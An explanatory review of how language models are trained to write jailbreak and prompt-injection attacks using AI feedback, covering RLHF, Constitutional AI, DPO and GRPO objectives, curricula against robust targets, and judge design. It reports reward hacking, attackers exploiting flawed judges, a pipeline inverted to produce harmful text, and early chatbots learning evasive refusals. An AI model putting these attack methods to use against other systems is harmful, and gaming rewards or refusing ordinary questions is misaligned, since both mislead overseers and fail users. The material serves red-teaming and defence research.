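# Training attack-prompt generators with AI feedback: how it works, how it compares with human red-teaming, and the risk of misuse

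## Red-teaming, preference training and AI feedback

Red-teaming a language model means trying to find its weaknesses by deliberately making it fail. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, writes text in reply to a prompt, and its developers usually train it to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a robbery. That training never covers every wording. A model that refuses a plain question may answer the same question inside a role-play, and nobody can list all the phrasings that work, so developers search for them. At first, people did nearly all of this searching. Researchers have since trained other language models to write the attacks and used another model to judge which ones succeed. Most of the techniques come from the methods developers already used to make chatbots polite and helpful.

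Definitions of red-teaming differ mainly in scope. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes it as a structured testing effort, often using adversarial methods, to find flaws in an AI system, including unforeseen behaviour and ways to misuse it. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, adds that a model's developers typically run the exercise themselves under controlled conditions, which separates it from hacking. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) also includes updating the model afterwards to avoid the outputs that the attacks produced. None of these definitions depends on the text of the attack. A red-teamer and a criminal can type the same prompt, but they differ in whether they have permission and in what happens to the result.

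### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a prompt that a user, acting as the attacker, writes to get a model to break its own safety rules. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, which diverts the model from the user's task. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a page that contains a line ordering the assistant to send the user's details to an outside address. The user is the victim here, and the attacker, as NIST points out, is a third party who controls something the model takes in. This weakness comes from the design of language models, which receive instructions and data through one channel, so text meant as data can act as an instruction. Databases have had a similar flaw, called SQL injection, for decades.

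People use these terms inconsistently. NIST calls the hidden kind *indirect* prompt injection. It also recognises a direct kind, in which the user's own text overrides the application designer's instructions, so a jailbreak can count as a prompt injection too. Willison (2024), a software developer, complained that people keep saying "prompt injection" when they mean "jailbreak". It is worth reserving "prompt injection" for the hidden kind, because the two attacks succeed in different ways. A jailbreak succeeds if the reply is harmful, which someone has to judge by reading it. For a prompt injection to succeed, the model only has to carry out the planted instruction, which may be harmless in itself, and a simple program can often detect whether it did.

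### Writing attacks and labelling outcomes

Human red-teamers have both written attacks and labelled the outcomes, often in the same sitting. Labelling means judging whether an attack worked or which of two replies was worse. The crowdworkers Ganguli and colleagues hired did both jobs. Writing attacks takes inventiveness, and one good idea is useful even if the same person's next ten fail. Labels have to be consistent because every later measurement depends on them.

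The most common of those numbers is the attack success rate. Lin and colleagues define the classical version as the number of adversarial queries with which the model complied, divided by the number of queries in the test set. Compliance is hard to judge. Some researchers search the reply for stock refusal phrases such as "I am sorry", and others ask a language model to judge, so two teams can report different rates for identical transcripts.

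Human raters often disagree with each other too. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) compared how Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers chose between pairs of replies. The two groups agreed about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Anthropic had largely let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, which may explain some of the disagreement. Still, the human labels usually used to check AI judges are themselves noisy.

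Because the jobs are separate, a machine can take over either one without the other. Knowing how developers had been using the human labels makes it easier to understand how a machine takes over the labelling.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards goals that people recognise more easily than they can define, such as giving good answers. The developer starts with a language model that already follows requests, asks people to choose the better of two answers, and trains a second model to predict their choices. The second model's scores then serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes RLHF as one of several training stages in current practice, alongside supervised training on example answers and a newer kind of reinforcement learning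 for tasks where a program can check the result.

In 2022, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with a model and choose between two replies after each message. Workers on the helpfulness task chose the better reply, while those on the red-teaming task chose the *more harmful* one. The conversation then continued from that reply, so red-teamers could exploit a weakness as far as possible. The first batch of data contained 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons.

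The second step is the preference model, a model trained on pairwise comparisons to give any output a score. Write r(A) for the score of reply A. The scores relate to people's choices through this formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If the two replies have equal scores, A has a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A lead of one point raises that to about 73%, and a lead of two points to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to fit the choices in the data, using a loss of −log P for each comparison, where P is the probability the model gave to the reply the person chose. The loss is therefore large when the model confidently predicts the wrong reply. Adding ten points to every reply's score changes no predictions, because only the differences between scores matter.

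Then comes the reinforcement learning. The chatbot (the "policy", in the jargon) writes a reply to a prompt, the preference model scores it, and the learning algorithm shifts the policy's weights so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Nobody reads these replies as they go by. Bai and colleagues also subtracted a KL penalty, a cost for drifting far from the starting model's distribution over text:

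total reward = r − λ × KL(policy, starting policy)

They set λ, the weight on the KL penalty, to 0.001. The KL divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was usually less than 0.1, and they suspected it was unnecessary.

Errors in a score matter more once a model is trained to maximise it. Bai and colleagues tested this by splitting their comparison data in half and training a separate preference model on each half. They trained policies against one preference model and used the other to check the results. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model supplying the reward gave higher scores than the other, because the policy had started to exploit quirks of the model it was trained against. This test probably understates the problem, since two models trained on halves of one dataset are likely to share some mistakes.

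The red-teaming data caused a second difficulty. A reply such as "I can't answer that" is about as harmless as possible and takes little skill to produce, so early policies learned to dodge questions, and some recommended therapy at any sign of distress. Because workers had always picked the worse reply, the data showed a lot about what to avoid but very little about how to answer a nasty question thoughtfully. Anthropic developed its next method partly to address this.

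### Constitutional AI

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) works like RLHF, except that a model provides the comparisons or scores instead of people. The standard early example is *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), also from Anthropic. The researchers used no human labels for harmfulness and instead wrote 16 short principles in ordinary English, which they called a constitution. One principle begins "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?" and continues with an instruction to choose the reply that a wise, ethical and polite person would give.

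In the first of two stages, an assistant trained only for helpfulness answers prompts that invite harmful replies, and it often complies. The same model then uses a principle to criticise its answer and rewrites it, going through this cycle four times. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a fresh model on the rewritten answers, which gave them a reasonably well-behaved starting point for the second stage.

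The second stage is the part that later work on attack generators borrows, and it runs as follows.

1. The model from the first stage writes two replies, A and B, to a harmful prompt.
2. A separate *feedback model* receives the conversation, both replies and one principle drawn at random from the 16, laid out as a multiple-choice question.
3. The researchers read off the probabilities that the feedback model gives to the options "A" and "B" and scale them to add up to one. The result is a soft label.
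4. A preference model learns from these labels, using the same pairwise formula as before.
5. Reinforcement learning trains the policy on the preference model's score.

A soft label carries more information than a hard label. If the feedback model puts 75% on A, the preference model is trained to give A the same probability, which by the formula means scoring A about 1.1 points above B. A hard label records only that A won, so training keeps widening the gap between the scores, even if the choice was close. Bai and colleagues got much better results from soft labels, and they thought this was because the feedback model's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that options it rated at 75% were right about 75% of the time.

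The feedback model's probabilities were poorly calibrated when it reasoned in writing before choosing. The reasoning usually committed the model to one response, which pushed the probabilities to nearly 0 or 1. A crude fix was to clamp every label to between 40% and 60%, so the target score gap for any comparison was at most about 0.4 points. Without the clamp, the trained assistant drifted towards extreme responses. Drawing a new principle for each comparison also made the preference model more robust than using the same one throughout.

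The feedback model labelled 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, one for each attack prompt. People had written 42,496 of those prompts in earlier red-teaming, and a language model had generated the other 140,335. People still made the helpfulness comparisons, and 135,296 of these went into the same preference model, so it was trained on both human and AI feedback. Reinforcement learning then used another 491,142 generated attack prompts. In total, people wrote about 6% of the attack prompts in the project.

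Crowdworkers rated the assistant trained on AI harm labels as clearly more harmless than one trained on human harm labels. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was somewhat uneven, because they told workers in these tests to prefer a reasoned refusal to an evasive one, whereas the human-labelled data dated from a period when workers had rewarded evasion. The result is therefore good evidence that AI labels work, but weaker evidence that they work better than human labels collected under the same instructions. Training could also still exploit flaws in the preference model. When trained too much, the assistant started adding boilerplate reassurance to its answers, telling people that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

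Constitutional AI used 140,335 machine-written attack prompts but did not train a model to write them. The researchers used few-shot prompting: they showed a pretrained model some existing examples and had it continue with more of the same. The model received no feedback on which prompts had drawn out a harmful reply, and its weights never changed, so it could imitate the human red-teamers but could not learn to write more effective attacks. Constitutional AI automated the labelling, but its generated attacks were variations on what people had already written.

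### A scorer that works in both directions

A scorer that can tell a harmful response from a harmless one can be used to reward either. This follows from the pairwise formula. If r is a harmlessness score, P is the probability that A is the less harmful of two replies. Replacing r with −r gives the probability that A is the more harmful one. This requires no new data or training, and the scorer keeps the same blind spots and the same accuracy on any set of comparisons.

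In Anthropic's red-teaming study, Ganguli and colleagues had crowdworkers pick the more harmful of two replies, then used those choices to train a model that scores *less* harmful replies higher. They chose that direction because they wanted a safer chatbot, but someone with another purpose could reverse the scores to favor more harmful replies.

With AI feedback, a few sentences of English set the training goal. These are easier to change than tens of thousands of human labels, and Bai and colleagues noted that their method had a dual use. In *Reverse Constitutional AI*, Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026) inverted the principles and ran the pipeline to train a model that produces harmful text, which they present as material for testing safeguards. To train an attack generator, the reward must also go to a different model from the one that gave the harmful reply. In the arrangement NIST describes,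 an attacker model writes a prompt, a target model answers it, and a classifier's verdict on the answer serves as the reward for training the attacker.

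## How an attack generator is trained

An attack generator learns by trial and error. The attacker model is an ordinary language model, often a small one, and in the basic setup only its weights change during training. The target can be a commercial system that the red-teamer reaches only by sending prompts and reading replies. One round of training works as follows.

1. The red-teamer draws a goal from a list. For a jailbreak, the goal describes the harmful content the reply should contain. For a prompt injection, it names an action, such as sending an email to an outside address.
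2. The attacker model reads the goal and writes several candidate prompts. The candidates differ because the model picks each word at random from its predicted probabilities.
3. The target answers each candidate. In a prompt injection test, the candidate reaches the target inside a document or web page.
4. The judge scores each answer.
5. A learning algorithm adjusts the attacker's weights so that high-scoring candidates become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

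The next round starts with the updated attacker. The algorithm gets one score for each whole prompt and has no access to the target's internals, so a single attempt doesn't show which word made the difference. It needs many attempts to separate useful phrasing from luck.

### The objective

Most of these methods pursue the same objective, which Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, set out in a form close to this:

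maximise the average of R(y) − β × KL(attacker, starting model)

R(y) is the judge's score for the target's reply y. The average covers the goals, the prompts the attacker might write and the replies the target might give. If the judge gives 1 for success and 0 for failure, a prompt that works on one try in five scores 0.2 on average. *Jailbreak-R1* (2025) uses the same objective, except that the score can also depend on the goal and the attack. A judge that sees only the reply may reward harmful text unrelated to the goal.

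The other term is the KL penalty, which is β times the KL divergence between the attacker and the starting model. Each prompt the attacker writes has a log ratio, which is the natural logarithm of the attacker's probability of writing it divided by the starting model's probability. The KL divergence is the average log ratio over the attacker's prompts. If the attacker has become 100 times as likely as the starting model to write a prompt, the log ratio is 4.6. With β at 0.1, the penalty for that prompt is 0.46, nearly half the highest score it could get from a judge whose scores stop at 1.

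Hong and colleagues include the penalty to keep the prompts close to natural language, since an attacker chasing scores alone may drift into gibberish. But researchers disagree about whether an attacker should have this penalty at all. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, a study of prompt injection, removed it. They point out that the KL divergence splits into two parts:

KL(attacker, starting model) = cross-entropy(attacker, starting model) − entropy(attacker)

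A KL penalty rewards entropy, which measures how varied the attacker's output is, and this variety helps the search for attacks. The penalty's cross-entropy part pulls the attacker back towards what the starting model would have written. This helps when developers train a chatbot, because the starting model behaves fairly well and staying near it limits reward hacking. But a general-purpose starting model is poor at attacking, so a good attacker has to move away from it. Yin and colleagues therefore kept only the entropy reward, and they had to switch it off above a certain level of variety because the prompts otherwise turned into incoherent text.

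### The first trained attacker

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) traces the idea of training one language model to red-team another back to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022). In the 2022 study, the target was a DeepMind chatbot built on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, and the attacker was another copy of Gopher. The researchers trained a smaller Gopher, with 1.4 billion parameters, as the judge, using conversations that people had labelled as offensive or not. It estimated the probability that a reply was offensive.

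The researchers first used Gopher as the attacker without training it. Given only the opening of a list of questions to ask someone, Gopher wrote 500,000 questions, and 3.7% of them drew an offensive reply. This produced 18,444 questions that worked as attacks, with almost no human effort. Showing Gopher five of these at a time as examples raised the rate to 7.7%, and fine-tuning it on them instead raised the rate to 8.7%.

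Reinforcement learning started from the fine-tuned model. The reward was −log(1 − p), where p is the judge's probability that the reply was offensive. The reward was 0.7 for a reply at 50%, 2.3 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%, so it was highest for replies that the judge rated almost certain to be offensive. The algorithm, advantage actor-critic, used an extra network to predict the reward, then made each question more or less likely depending on whether its actual reward was above or below the prediction.

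Perez and colleagues combined this reward with a KL penalty and tried three weights for the penalty. They tested 2,598 questions from each method and another 2,598 that paid human adversaries had written for an earlier dataset.

| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Three-word phrases that were unique |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher, no training | 3.7% | 70.5% |
| Gopher, shown examples | 7.7% | 66.8% |
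| Gopher, fine-tuned on failures | 8.7% | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, KL weight 0.40 | 13.9% | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, KL weight 0.35 | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, KL weight 0.30 | 42.3% | 23.3% |
| Human adversaries | 11.7% | 69.1% |

Lowering the weight from 0.40 to 0.30 tripled the rate of offensive replies but made the questions far more repetitive. At the lowest weight, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible often led to an offensive answer. The attacker's convergence on a few near-identical successful prompts is called mode collapse.

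The 42.3% therefore shows how reliably the attacker could exploit one weakness, but gives little indication of how many weaknesses the chatbot had. The same classifier supplied the reward and measured the result, so some of the increase may come from replies it wrongly labelled offensive. It was right about 84.5% of the time on human-labelled conversations. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the human adversaries wrote their questions for other chatbots, while the attacker was trained against this one. Even so, the experiment showed that a classifier's score was enough to train a language model to attack.

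### Where the score comes from

Although a classifier gave the scores in this experiment, the training was closer to RLHF than to strict RLAIF. In strict RLAIF, the labels come from a model's own judgement. Here, people had decided which conversations were offensive, and the classifier extended their decisions to new replies. The training differed from standard RLHF in using labels on single replies instead of comparisons between replies.

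In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) train an attacker model on preference pairs judged by AI. The attacker writes two versions of a request, the target model answers both, and a judge model picks the more successful attack. If the request is harmful, the winner is the version whose reply complies more fully. The judge also rejects a version that changes the meaning of the original request if the other version keeps it. People write the judge's instructions but don't label any of the attacks.

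An AI can also give a score directly. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), an early comparison on three text-generation tasks, calls this direct-RLAIF. The method skips the separate preference model that Constitutional AI used, and in that study it did better than the version that trained one. The simplest score is yes or no. In *PISmith*'s question-answering tests, for example, GPT-4o-mini reads the planted instruction and the target's reply, then judges whether the reply followed the instruction.

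Sometimes a program can check whether an attack worked, so neither a person nor a model has to judge it. Perez and colleagues searched 100,000 of their chatbot's replies for text in the form of a phone number and found it in 3,206 of them. They didn't train an attacker on that search, but their method allows a program like this to supply the reward. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of simulated office tasks for AI agents, checks whether the agent actually sent the email or transferred the money. An attacker that learns from such a check is using reinforcement learning, but neither human nor AI feedback. Several of the 2026 systems below learn wholly or partly from checks of this kind, so "AI feedback" describes the field only loosely. The source of the reward also determines which mistakes an attacker can exploit.

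### Learning from pairs

When a judge has picked the better of two attacks, direct preference optimisation (DPO) can update the attacker without a separate preference model. It works by treating the attacker's own probabilities as scores. For an attack x, define

h(x) = β × log(attacker's probability of x / starting model's probability of x)

The loss for one pair is then

loss = −log[1 / (1 + e^(h(loser) − h(winner)))]

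This is the loss that trains a preference model in RLHF, with h in place of the score r.

The justification comes from the known solution to the objective with the KL penalty. For the best possible attacker, the probability of each prompt is its starting probability multiplied by e^(R/β), where R is now the prompt's average score, scaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging this gives R = h + a constant. The constant is the same for every prompt written for the same goal, so it cancels when two such prompts are compared. So if the judge's choices follow the pairwise formula, fitting h to those choices moves the attacker towards the solution of the original objective.

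At the start of training, the attacker and the starting model are identical, so every h is 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the winner becomes more likely and the loser less likely. Paulus and colleagues set β to 0.1. At that value, predicting a 75% preference for the winner requires the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's to grow about 59,000-fold. Because the probability of a prompt is the product of the probabilities of its words, small changes to each word are enough. If both prompts have 100 words, each word's probability has to change by only about 6%, up in the winner and down in the loser.

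Preference pairs can also be built from individual scores, without a judge comparing attacks directly. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) samples many attacks, scores them, and pairs high scorers with low scorers for DPO.

Ordinary DPO gives every pair the same weight, including pairs in which one attack was only slightly better. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, weight the pairs by how clear the win was. Their attacker plants instructions for an AI agent that uses tools, and for each malicious aim the researchers have a reference sequence of tool calls that would achieve it. The score is the share of this sequence that the agent completes in order. In one banking example, the sequence was to look up scheduled payments and then make two transfers, so an agent that stopped after the lookup would score 1/3. The loss becomes

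loss = −(winner's score − loser's score) × log[1 / (1 + e^(h(loser) − h(winner)))]

A pair with scores of 1 and 0 counts three times as much as one with scores of 2/3 and 1/3. Zhu and Yang discarded pairs whose scores differed by less than 0.1, which left 16,143 pairs for training. A program calculates the scores, so the method is not RLAIF even though it uses preference pairs.

The method's main advantage is that two failed attacks can still form a useful pair if one got further than the other. Its drawbacks are that someone has to know the sequence in advance, and that an agent that does the same damage by another route gets too little credit. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, the trained attacker succeeded in 77.1% of tests, against 58.3% for the best rival automatic method. This evidence is limited because the held-out Slack set had only 16 combinations of user task and malicious aim, and the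 gap amounts to about three of them.

### Learning from scores

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) uses scores instead of pairs. The attacker writes a group of K prompts for the same goal, and the algorithm compares each score with the rest of the group. The group's average takes over the job of the extra network that Perez and colleagues trained to predict rewards, which makes training cheaper. Each prompt gets an *advantage*:

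advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose four prompts score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8. Their average is 0.3 and their standard deviation is about 0.29, so the advantages are about −0.69, −0.69, −0.34 and 1.71. The update makes the fourth prompt more likely and the other three less likely, with a smaller reduction for the third because its score is closer to the average.

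GRPO clips the training objective so that one update, based on only four prompts, does not change the attacker too much. In *PISmith*, once the attacker has become 20% more likely to write a successful prompt than it was when it sampled the group, making that prompt even more likely does not improve the objective further. The attacker then writes new prompts and the process repeats.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages depend only on relative scores, so they would be practically the same if all four scores were ten times smaller. This lets the attacker learn from a group of weak attempts, but it can also magnify noise. If a judge gives three failed attacks 0.10 and a fourth 0.11, the fourth gets an advantage of about 1.73, slightly more than the clear success in the first example.

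Paulus and colleagues tried both DPO and GRPO. They trained the target alongside the attacker, so their main measure was how well the target resisted attacks afterwards. After DPO with a judge that compared replies in pairs, 4.7% of the attack prompts in HarmBench, a standard test, still produced harmful replies. The figure was 14.9% after GRPO with a judge that scored replies one at a time, and 14.1% after DPO with the same kind of scoring. Most of the gap between the first two results therefore seems to come from the judge, which was more useful when it compared replies than when it scored them. They also caution that GRPO might do better with more tuning or a better reward.

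### When every attack fails

All these methods need some attacks to do better than others. Against a well-defended target, a judge that answers yes or no will often answer no to the whole group. Every score and every advantage is then 0, and the attacker has no success to learn from. The advantages are also 0 when every attack in a group succeeds, because the scores are all equal.

Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, call a group informative if it contains at least one success and one failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, then

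P(informative) = 1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

The term (1 − s)^K is the chance that all K attempts fail, and s^K is the chance that they all succeed. With a success rate of 1% and eight attempts per group, about 8% of groups contain both successes and failures. The rest use up queries but provide no training signal about what works. At a success rate of 0.1%, fewer than one group in 100 is informative. Larger groups are more likely to be informative, but they require more queries. At a success rate of 1%, making half of the groups informative takes 69 attempts per goal.

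*PISmith* examined training when successes are rare but do occur. The target was Meta-SecAlign-8B, an open model fine-tuned by its developers to resist prompt injection. Plain GRPO failed for two reasons. First, the attacker copied the few prompts that happened to work, so its output became uniform and it stopped finding new attacks. Second, the rare successes had too little influence on the update, even though a success reveals a real weakness and a failure only rules out one phrasing. In a group of 15 with one success, that success has an advantage of 3.74 and each failure has −0.27, so the 14 failures together carry as much weight as the success.

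PISmith addresses each problem. It rewards varied output, more strongly when few attacks succeed, and gives successful prompts extra weight in proportion to their rarity. The researchers tested the trained attackers on 13 sets of tasks and measured the share of individual attempts that succeeded. Plain GRPO, which still had its KL penalty, reached 5%. Adding extra weight for successes raised this only to 9%, because the attacker still stopped exploring too early. Rewarding variety without the extra weight gave 57%, and combining the two gave 87%. The attacker had trained on 100 examples from one of the 13 sets, so it had not simply memorised attacks for particular tasks.

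*Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) uses AI feedback to provide a training signal when no attack has succeeded. The system keeps the best attack so far, and a feedback model compares each new attack with it and estimates the probability that the new one is more effective. The GRPO reward combines this probability with programmatic checks on whether the attack worked and whether the agent still finished the user's task, so two failed attacks can receive different rewards.

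The AI comparison helped most where successes were rare. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, removing it reduced the attack success rate against GPT-5-nano, the harder target, from 36.57% to 25.00%. Against GPT-4.1-nano, the rate fell only from 97.69% to 95.14%. Keeping the comparison but freezing the attacker's weights gave 19.44% against GPT-5-nano, so training the attacker also mattered. The comparison only estimates which attack is more promising, and a wrong estimate trains the attacker toward weaker attacks until a real success corrects it.

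PISmith's remedies cannot help if no attack ever works. *Climbing the Hill* reported this result in September 2026. The researchers used PISmith to train attackers against two models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, Luna and Terra, and the attackers had a 0% success rate on both. The tests came from AgentDyn, a benchmark with 560 prompt injection cases in simulated environments. Yin and colleagues use the term "cold-start problem" for this situation, in which the attacker cannot learn how to succeed until one of its attacks works.

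The solution is a curriculum. The attacker trains first against a weaker target and then against a stronger one, with the same tasks and learning algorithm throughout. The choice of weaker target mattered. After starting on one weak model, the attacker succeeded against Luna at least once in ten attempts in only 1.4% of test cases, but after starting on a somewhat tougher model it did so in 87.5%. An intermediate stage also helped against Terra, which is more robust than Luna. An attacker that went straight from the first stage to Terra reached 1.6%, while one that trained against Luna in between reached 45.0%.

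Before the Terra stage began, the researchers measured both attackers' starting success rates. The attacker that skipped the middle stage failed in all 1,800 attempts, though the researchers note that a true success rate as high as about 1 in 600 would fit this result. The attacker that had trained against Luna succeeded in 1.9% of attempts. Its successes were concentrated in a few tasks. Only 6.1% of tasks had even one success in ten attempts, so about 94% of ten-attempt groups would have contained no success. Training still worked, so the attacker needed only occasional successes at the start of a stage.

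Before starting a new stage of training, developers can freeze the attacker and count its successes against the next target. This test takes little compute, and if the attacker has no successes, they need an easier target first.

A trained attacker can also provide the first successes against a model it was not trained on. The Terra attacker worked on six other models without further training. Given ten attempts per test case, it succeeded in 95.4% of cases against DeepSeek V4 Flash, the easiest of the six, and in 21.8% against Gemini 3.6 Flash, the hardest. The untrained attacker scored 0% on five of the six and 0.2% on the other. On Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, more training raised the Terra attacker's success rate from 35.5% to 82.3%. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most robust model in its family, its success rate was 7.3%. That was high enough to start another stage by the researchers' criterion,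 but they could not afford the queries.

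## What the AI judge rewards, and how it goes wrong

DPO and GRPO both rely on the judge's score without checking whether the attack worked. If the judge gives a harmless reply a high score, training reinforces the prompt that produced it, just as it would for a real success. What the attack generator learns therefore depends on how the red-teamer builds the judge.

### Ways to build a judge

The simplest judge is a general harm classifier such as Meta's Llama Guard, a model that labels text safe or unsafe according to a fixed list of categories. It is easy to reuse because it needs no description of the attack's goal, but this also means that an attacker meant to elicit malware can earn the reward by getting the target to swear. In 2024, OpenAI's researchers found that attacks passed a general grader but missed their goals. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar,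 Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) also notes that safety datasets contain few examples of newer problems such as data theft, so these classifiers will probably miss them.

Giving the judge the goal as well as the reply helps it ignore unrelated harm. Padmakumar and colleagues do this with five yes/no questions for each goal, worded so that "yes" means the harmful behaviour occurred. A language model writes the questions from a short description of the goal, so adding a goal takes almost no work.

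Rubrics can give partial credit. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, GPT-4.1 scores each reply from 0 to 10 on relevance, harm and detail, and the reward is the relevance score multiplied by the sum of the other two. A harmful, detailed reply about the wrong subject therefore earns nothing, whereas adding the three scores would give it up to two-thirds of the maximum. But a relevant, detailed reply can still earn up to half the maximum without being harmful.

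*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) is a comparison of commercial models' safeguards by the research group FAR.AI. It scores each reply on three criteria, and all three scores must clear a threshold. The reply has to comply with the request, address the attacker's goal and contain at least half of the harmful details on a checklist. To write each checklist, the researchers collected ten replies to the request from a jailbroken model and merged the key information.

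The judge can also be a program, as in AgentDojo. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) pair every task in *IH-Challenge*, a training dataset from OpenAI, with a Python grader, which might check whether a reply contains a secret PIN. They chose programs because they consider model judges prone to reward hacking, but this meant leaving out jailbreaks entirely, since a program can't grade them objectively.

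A program is also only as reliable as the evidence it reads. In *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing*, Fujiyama and Shamim (2026) examined 15 rules that a security tool used to confirm an attack had worked, and fooled nine of them. Those nine relied on text or structure the adversary had written, while the other six relied on something the adversary couldn't control, such as a secret known only to the tester or a new check of the server's records. The typical AI judge was harder to fool than a rule that read the adversary's text. To get a false confirmation, the adversary had to control about 50% of the response for the judge, but only 2% for the rule. An attack generator can influence the target's reply in a similar way, so a telltale phrase in the reply is weaker evidence of success than proof that money has left the account.

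The judge also has to rule out attacks that no real adversary could carry out. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's large-scale project to train attackers. It warns that an attacker can "cheat" by changing parts of the target's environment that a real adversary couldn't reach. The project screens attacks with programs and model judges, and an invalid attack earns zero reward whatever the target does.

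### An attacker for unfamiliar goals

Padmakumar and colleagues at Nvidia wanted an attacker that could pursue a goal it had never trained on, given only a plain-English description of it. They took their goals from garak, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language models. Most of the training goals were kinds of offensive speech, such as insults and threats. The held-out goals mostly involved code, including writing malware and importing software packages that don't exist.

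For each goal, a large model, Qwen3-235B, wrote specific examples, ways to disguise the request and the five yes/no questions. Combining the examples and disguises gave 36,220 training prompts. The attacker was the much smaller Qwen3-8B, trained with GRPO. In the best setup, a successful attack earned 1, a failed one 0 and a badly formatted one −0.2. Either the standard Qwen3-8B or the target model answered the yes/no questions. Using the target generally produced better attackers, even though it was judging whether its own replies were harmful.

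An attacker's success on the training goals was a poor guide to its success on new ones. The best attacker succeeded in 85% of attempts on the training goals, compared with 33.89% for untrained Qwen3-8B. On the held-out goals, it succeeded in 29.35%, compared with 20.87% for the untrained model. A second attacker, trained against a different target, did worse than the first on the training goals but reached 37.8% on the held-out goals.

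The 85% is less impressive than it looks because the final test used the same sets of questions as the training reward. A larger model judged the test, but an attacker that had learned to exploit a loosely worded question would still do well on both. The held-out results are better evidence because garak's own detectors scored them, mostly by searching replies for patterns. Those detectors also make mistakes. For example, the malware detector only checks for computer code and doesn't recognise some languages, such as PowerShell. The researchers would have preferred human evaluation, but judging many of these replies takes specialist knowledge.

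In an earlier experiment, the reward came directly from a detector that counted any code as malware. The attacker learned to exploit this with vague requests for a security script. The target could answer with ordinary code, and the attack still earned the full reward. Padmakumar and colleagues saw little of this after they switched to many goals and written questions, though they based this on samples they had read.

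### Labels from people and labels from models

The yes/no questions avoid the cost of human labeling. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested what human labels add, using a GPT-3 model now long out of date. They wanted to make the model state obvious falsehoods. Before training a classifier or an attacker, they collected 20,000 of the model's statements and had two people label each one.

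After looking at these statements, the researchers changed their definition of failure. Many statements were opinions, or too vague or obscure to call true or false, so the researchers added a third label, "neither". Combining each pair of labels, they counted 60% of the statements as true, 22% as false and 18% as neither. The two people gave the same label 60.5% of the time and contradicted each other on 11.7% of statements. In the rest, one of them chose "neither".

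The researchers trained a classifier on these labels, then trained an attacker on the classifier's score. The share of the target's statements classified as false rose from 30% to 74%. The attacker learned to write prompts about American party politics, which elicited claims resembling misinformation. Few of the labelled statements were about politics, so the classifier apparently generalized to new subjects. The evidence that these claims were actually false comes mainly from examples.

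Casper and colleagues then repeated the training with labels from other sources, including CREAK, an existing dataset of true and false claims. The attack appeared even more successful, with the CREAK classifier labeling 95% of the target's statements false. But the text was mostly toxic or violent and made no claims that could be true or false, and the classifier had no "neither" label for it. The classifier had also labeled 61% of the target's ordinary statements false, nearly three times the share that humans labeled false.

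That comparison changed both the text and the set of labels. A cleaner one kept the same 20,000 statements and three labels but used ChatGPT to label them. ChatGPT agreed with people on 54% of statements, not far below the rate at which two people agree. But it did worse on "false", the label that mattered, which it gave to only about a quarter of the statements that people had called false. The attacker again learned to score well with the classifier without drawing out real falsehoods. Current models would probably label better than the 2023 version of ChatGPT, but they would still benefit from a definition of failure based on what the target actually produces.

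People had to make 40,000 judgements before attack training could begin, and a new kind of failure would need a new set of judgements. More recent projects often let a model do the scoring and have people check a sample.

### How often judges and people agree

People agree well on whether an attack succeeded when success is precisely defined. In *JailMeter* (2026), three annotators judged whether replies completely answered a malicious question, and their agreement on 100 replies gave a kappa of 0.86, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Timm and colleagues report 0.80 for two annotators. Both sets of labels are much more consistent than Anthropic's loosely defined comparisons from 2022.

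*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) tested an older generation of judges and found that GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three experts 88% of the time, while several open alternatives did so about 80% of the time. One of those alternatives counted 23% of failed jailbreaks as successes. Timm and colleagues built a more recent three-part judge that agreed with people on 89.0% of 600 attempts. It counted only 2.3% of failures as successes but missed 23.6% of real successes, as expected from a judge that requires three conditions at once.

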